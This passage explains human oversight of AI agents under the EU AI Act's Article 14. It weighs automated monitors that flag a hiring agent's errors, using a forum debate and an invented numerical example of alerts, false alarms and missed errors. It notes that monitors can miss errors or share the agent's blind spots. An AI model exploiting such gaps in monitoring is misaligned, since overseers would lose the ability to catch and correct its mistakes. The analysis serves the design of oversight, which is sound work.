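A second program can watch the agent and alert a recruiter when a step looks wrong. The case for such monitors is that they help people oversee systems that nobody could otherwise follow. The draft standard accepts intervention triggered by an alert as a kind of oversight measure, so it already allows software to influence what people look at. A user named Remy Wehrung, in a forum discussion under Phiri's *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (2026) on a Commission website, argued that people need not do all the monitoring themselves and that automated supervisors could check that human oversight remains available and effective.

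The case against these monitors is that Article 14 requires oversight by natural persons, and people can't act on an error that the monitor never shows them. Mototsugu Shiraki replied to Wehrung that a monitor can verify that an oversight step took place, but can't supply a person's reasons if nobody recorded them. Another participant, Royce Priem, added that the system has to record at the time whether the person could still reverse the action. These are individual opinions, not the Commission's.

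An invented example shows why both sides have a point. Of the hiring agent's 400,000 monthly steps, 2,000 are wrong. A monitor flags 90% of the wrong steps and 2% of the correct ones, producing 9,760 alerts. At one minute each, recruiters need about 163 hours to check the alerts, compared with almost 6,700 hours to check every step. But more than four-fifths of the alerts are false alarms, and the monitor misses 200 errors, which would remain even if recruiters corrected every error they saw. If they correct 80% of those, 560 errors remain in total. The result may be worse if the monitor uses the same model as the agent, because the two may make the same mistakes.

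A monitor is best seen as supporting oversight if it brings a person a case they can understand while they can still change the outcome, and as a design control if it blocks a step by itself. If it also dismisses alerts by itself, the provider can't claim that a person judged those cases.

The provider must also measure the errors the monitor misses. Reviewers sampling unflagged steps at random would have to check more than 5,800 for a 95% chance of finding even one of the 200 errors. Planting errors, as in the test with recruiters, takes less work.

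### If no measure is effective

The provider can first narrow the intended purpose. The hiring company could sell an agent that sorts and summarises applications but has no access to email. The maker of the grid software could restrict it to lines whose load a second line can carry if the software disconnects the first by mistake. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a provider should describe such limits clearly and consistently in all its materials. Removing a function is safer than forbidding its use, because an employer under pressure may foreseeably ignore the instructions.

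This also affects companies that sell agents for general office work. Under the draft, if a company's materials present a system as broadly applicable and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses, particularly when they are feasible and foreseeable. A company that cannot make its office agent safe for hiring therefore has to exclude hiring throughout its materials.

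If a narrower purpose doesn't solve the problem, the provider must not sell the system. Even if automatic limits made the residual risk acceptable, a system that nobody can understand or stop would still breach Article 14. Adding a reviewer who can't change the outcome would not help. If the system is already on the market, the provider must take corrective action under Article 20.
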